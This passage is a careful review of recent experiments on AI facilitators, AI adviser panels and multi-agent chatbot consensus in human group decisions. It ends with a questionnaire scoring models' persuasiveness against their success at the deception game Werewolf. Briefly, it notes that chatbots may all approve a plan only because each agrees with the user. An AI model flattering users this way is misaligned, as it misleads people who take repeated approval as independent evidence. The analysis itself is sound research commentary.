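Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with an AI that could also play devil's advocate. Their 414 participants, in 138 groups of three, chose between three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated average, good or exceptional. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members of a group saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that the others didn't. Candidate A was the best choice, with four exceptional ratings to the others' three each, but one member's facts favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C.

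The facilitator ran on GPT-5. When someone posted a message, the model scored a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a case for a rival candidate from 0 to 100 for how much each would help. It sent the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70. Some groups shared one facilitator, whose messages everyone saw, and in others each member had a private one. The facilitator's prompt left out the candidates' ratings but named the attributes that members held privately, whereas a facilitator in an ordinary meeting would rarely know who knows what.

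All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups (32.6%) without a facilitator. With either kind of facilitator, all three did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), a significant improvement.

This measure counts a group as right only if its vote was unanimous, and the AI made unanimity much more common. The published odds ratios imply that 23 of the 46 groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, compared with 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one. The best candidate won 65% of the unanimous votes without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. The AI therefore seems to have helped mainly by bringing groups to agreement, and it hardly changed how often an agreed decision was right. Some of the 23 divided groups without a facilitator may have had two votes for the best candidate, and a majority rule would have counted those groups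 as right.

### Shared and private facilitators

Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private facilitators and 1.7 for groups with none. Only the difference between the shared facilitator and no facilitator was significant. Participants also rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some participants with private facilitators disliked not seeing what their teammates saw. But groups made the same number of right decisions with either kind.

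To see why, Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group had seen enough facts by the end to identify A as the best candidate.

| | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups where all three members had seen enough | 15 | 12 | 19 |
| Of these, chose A | 9 (60%) | 10 (83%) | 13 (68%) |
| Groups where at least one member had not | 31 | 34 | 27 |
| Of these, chose A | 6 (19%) | 16 (47%) | 13 (48%) |

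These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the extra information mattered. Suppose groups with a shared facilitator had learned as much as they did, but had turned it into right decisions only as often as groups without one (60% and 19%). They would then have been right about

(19 × 0.60 + 27 × 0.19) / 46 ≈ 36%

of the time. The extra information would therefore account for only about 4 of the 24 points of improvement, and better use of the information for the rest. With private facilitators, the same calculation gives 30%, slightly less than with no facilitator, so better use would account for the whole gain. The estimate is crude, because some of these categories contain few groups and the researchers did not control how much each group shared. "Better use" also includes the greater tendency to vote unanimously.

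### Too little disagreement or missing information?

In the hiring experiment, the members' facts pointed to three different candidates, and one member already had a reason to prefer the right one. Without a facilitator, two-thirds of the groups still failed to agree on that candidate, so too little disagreement at the start can't have been the main problem.

In the city experiment, by contrast, all five members had reason to prefer the same wrong city, and the AI had no instruction to argue for another. Bringing out more facts didn't help. This fits the hidden profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Facts may help more when a group member already has a reason to take them seriously.

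The better result in the hiring experiment may not be due to the AI devil's advocate. The hiring groups were smaller, knew the exact rule for identifying the best option, worked with a newer model and could earn a bonus for a correct unanimous vote. Their facilitator also combined three kinds of message, which Córdova and colleagues did not test separately.

An objection can also fail because the objector lacks the facts to support it. In the suspect example, an AI that asks "What if the suspect is innocent?" is suggesting the right answer but knows none of the three facts that would prove it. The question helps only if it prompts Ana, Ben and Cara to say what they know. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using human devil's advocacy made better decisions in such a task than groups with free discussion, but had more ill feeling. It cautions that the benefit may shrink when the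 profile is more strongly hidden, which is what we would expect if an advocate can't replace missing facts.

A direct test would give some groups a complete list of the facts after members had formed their first preferences, give others a devil's advocate, and give the rest both or neither. If the list alone led groups to the right option, missing information would be the main cause of their mistakes. If groups with the list kept choosing the wrong option until someone objected, the main cause would be a lack of disagreement.

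### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Missing facts aren't a problem when one person has the whole file, but that person may still misjudge it and want several opinions. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 Japanese-speaking online workers make predictions with a panel of one, three or five AIs. Each participant did one of three tasks:

- Income: whether an American in data from around 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year.
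- Recidivism: whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.
- Dating: whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

For each of 50 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the panel's advice and answered again. Every adviser was a simple prediction program that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote the advisers' explanations.

People were right about 64% of the time before the advice. In the income task, average accuracy after the advice was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one and 68% with three. Both differences were significant, but panel size made no reliable difference in the recidivism task. Accuracy was not reliably higher with five AIs than with one in any task, although this doesn't show that five are worse than three.

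Larger panels help most when their members make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of the time, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If all the advisers make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many there are. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were variants of one kind of program and had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes.

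How much people deferred to a panel depended strongly on whether it was unanimous. The table covers cases in panels of three where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| How often people switched to the majority's answer | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panel, right | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Split panel, majority right | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Unanimous panel, wrong | 79% | 58% | 68% |
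| Split panel, majority wrong | 40% | 25% | 35% |

A single dissenting AI roughly halved the rate at which people gave up a right answer, but it left more of their mistakes uncorrected, so whether dissent helps on balance depends on how often the majority is right. Confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice, which is sensible if the advisers are at least partly independent. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous advice is right about 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right only 70%.

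With panels of five, people became more accurate after a four-to-one split in all three tasks, but not reliably after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the difference to confusion. But the researchers didn't assign panels to agree or disagree, so the cases with three-to-two splits may also have been harder. The same problem affects the comparison in the table. The figures for unanimous wrong panels also probably come from few cases.

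Another 88 people saw panels of three AI advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style. These features made no reliable difference to the participants' accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

### Agreeing with one another or with the user

The advisers in this experiment never saw the participant's answer, so their agreement with one another couldn't be sycophantic. But when someone tells three chatbots about a plan and all three approve, they may agree with one another only because each of them agrees with the user. Approval from advisers that always agree with the user is no evidence that a plan is good, however many of them approve.

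*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) distinguishes between following a group to fit in and following it because its opinion is treated as evidence. It notes that each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge. Copies of one AI model are not distinct sources, but users may still treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied whom the AIs agreed with. Each of the 127 participants discussed one factual claim and one question of values with three GPT-4o chatbots. In one condition, all three chatbots opposed the participant throughout. In another, two supported the participant and one opposed them. In a third, the panel began the same way, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

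On factual claims, united opposition changed people's opinions fastest and most, while a lone opponent alongside two supporters changed them least. Opinions on questions of values changed less and followed no consistent pattern. Confidence on the factual claims also rose faster with united opposition than with a lone opponent. When the supporters gradually changed sides, confidence rose later but ended higher than with a lone opponent. People may have felt that the evidence was growing as more advisers agreed, even though the same model produced every adviser's responses.

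Some participants dismissed the two agreeing chatbots as "yes-men" and considered the dissenting one more independent. Others became more attached to their own view when the opposition seemed scripted.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of unanimity, because the united panel also contained more opponents and no supporters. It had no condition in which all three chatbots supported the user, which would most closely match consulting several sycophantic advisers. Lee and Lee measured opinions and confidence, not accuracy, so the faster change could have been an improvement or a mistake.

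Consistency also seems to matter when several AIs join a group of people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that the AIs' influence on people depended on the AIs agreeing at the start and staying consistent. Without that consistency, people converged more readily with one another. People also tended to resist contributions they thought came from an AI, although this competed with pressure to conform to what the group was already saying.

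### Scoring a model's behaviour with a questionnaire

The researchers had told the chatbots in that group chat to support or oppose people. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, instead tried to measure a tendency that models already have and relate it to how groups perform. Their questionnaire, DecisionQE, has 70 items about situations such as negotiation and public speaking. More persuasive answers score closer to 100, and more compliant answers, which accommodate other people, score closer to 0.

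The models' average scores ranged only from 86.0 to 94.6, so even the most "compliant" models usually gave persuasive answers. Scores were similar across repeated runs, so the measure is stable, but it may not reflect how the models behave in a real discussion. Compliance in this sense is also different from sycophancy, because accommodating someone can be the right response to what they have said.

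He and colleagues then had the models play Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two secret werewolves try to survive while the others try to identify and vote them out. The more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games, and the more persuasive ones 40% to 51%. Each model's figure comes from 72 games, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The models also differ in general ability, so the questionnaire score may not explain why some won more often.

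In a further test with fixed roles, the researchers concluded that compliant models make better werewolves because they attract less suspicion. The werewolves won 45% of games in two line-ups that the researchers describe as having compliant werewolves, and 10% in two with persuasive ones. But the published results indicate that GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, and GPT-4.1 played the werewolves in both line-ups with the 10% win rate. They also indicate that the two most compliant models played the werewolves in two line-ups, winning 45% of games in one and 20% in the other. With 20 games per line-up, chance could explain much of this variation, but the results give little support to the idea that compliance was the cause.

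The games with people show even less. Each of the 20 games had one person and seven models. The person's side won 7 of the 10 games in which the person was with the villagers and 8 of the 10 in which the person was a werewolf. The 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 93% and 44% to 97%. Only 12 of the 20 people recruited were eligible, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 35 on a questionnaire where lower scores mean greater compliance. Because each game had only one person, the games can't show whether a model's score predicts how it would change a human group.
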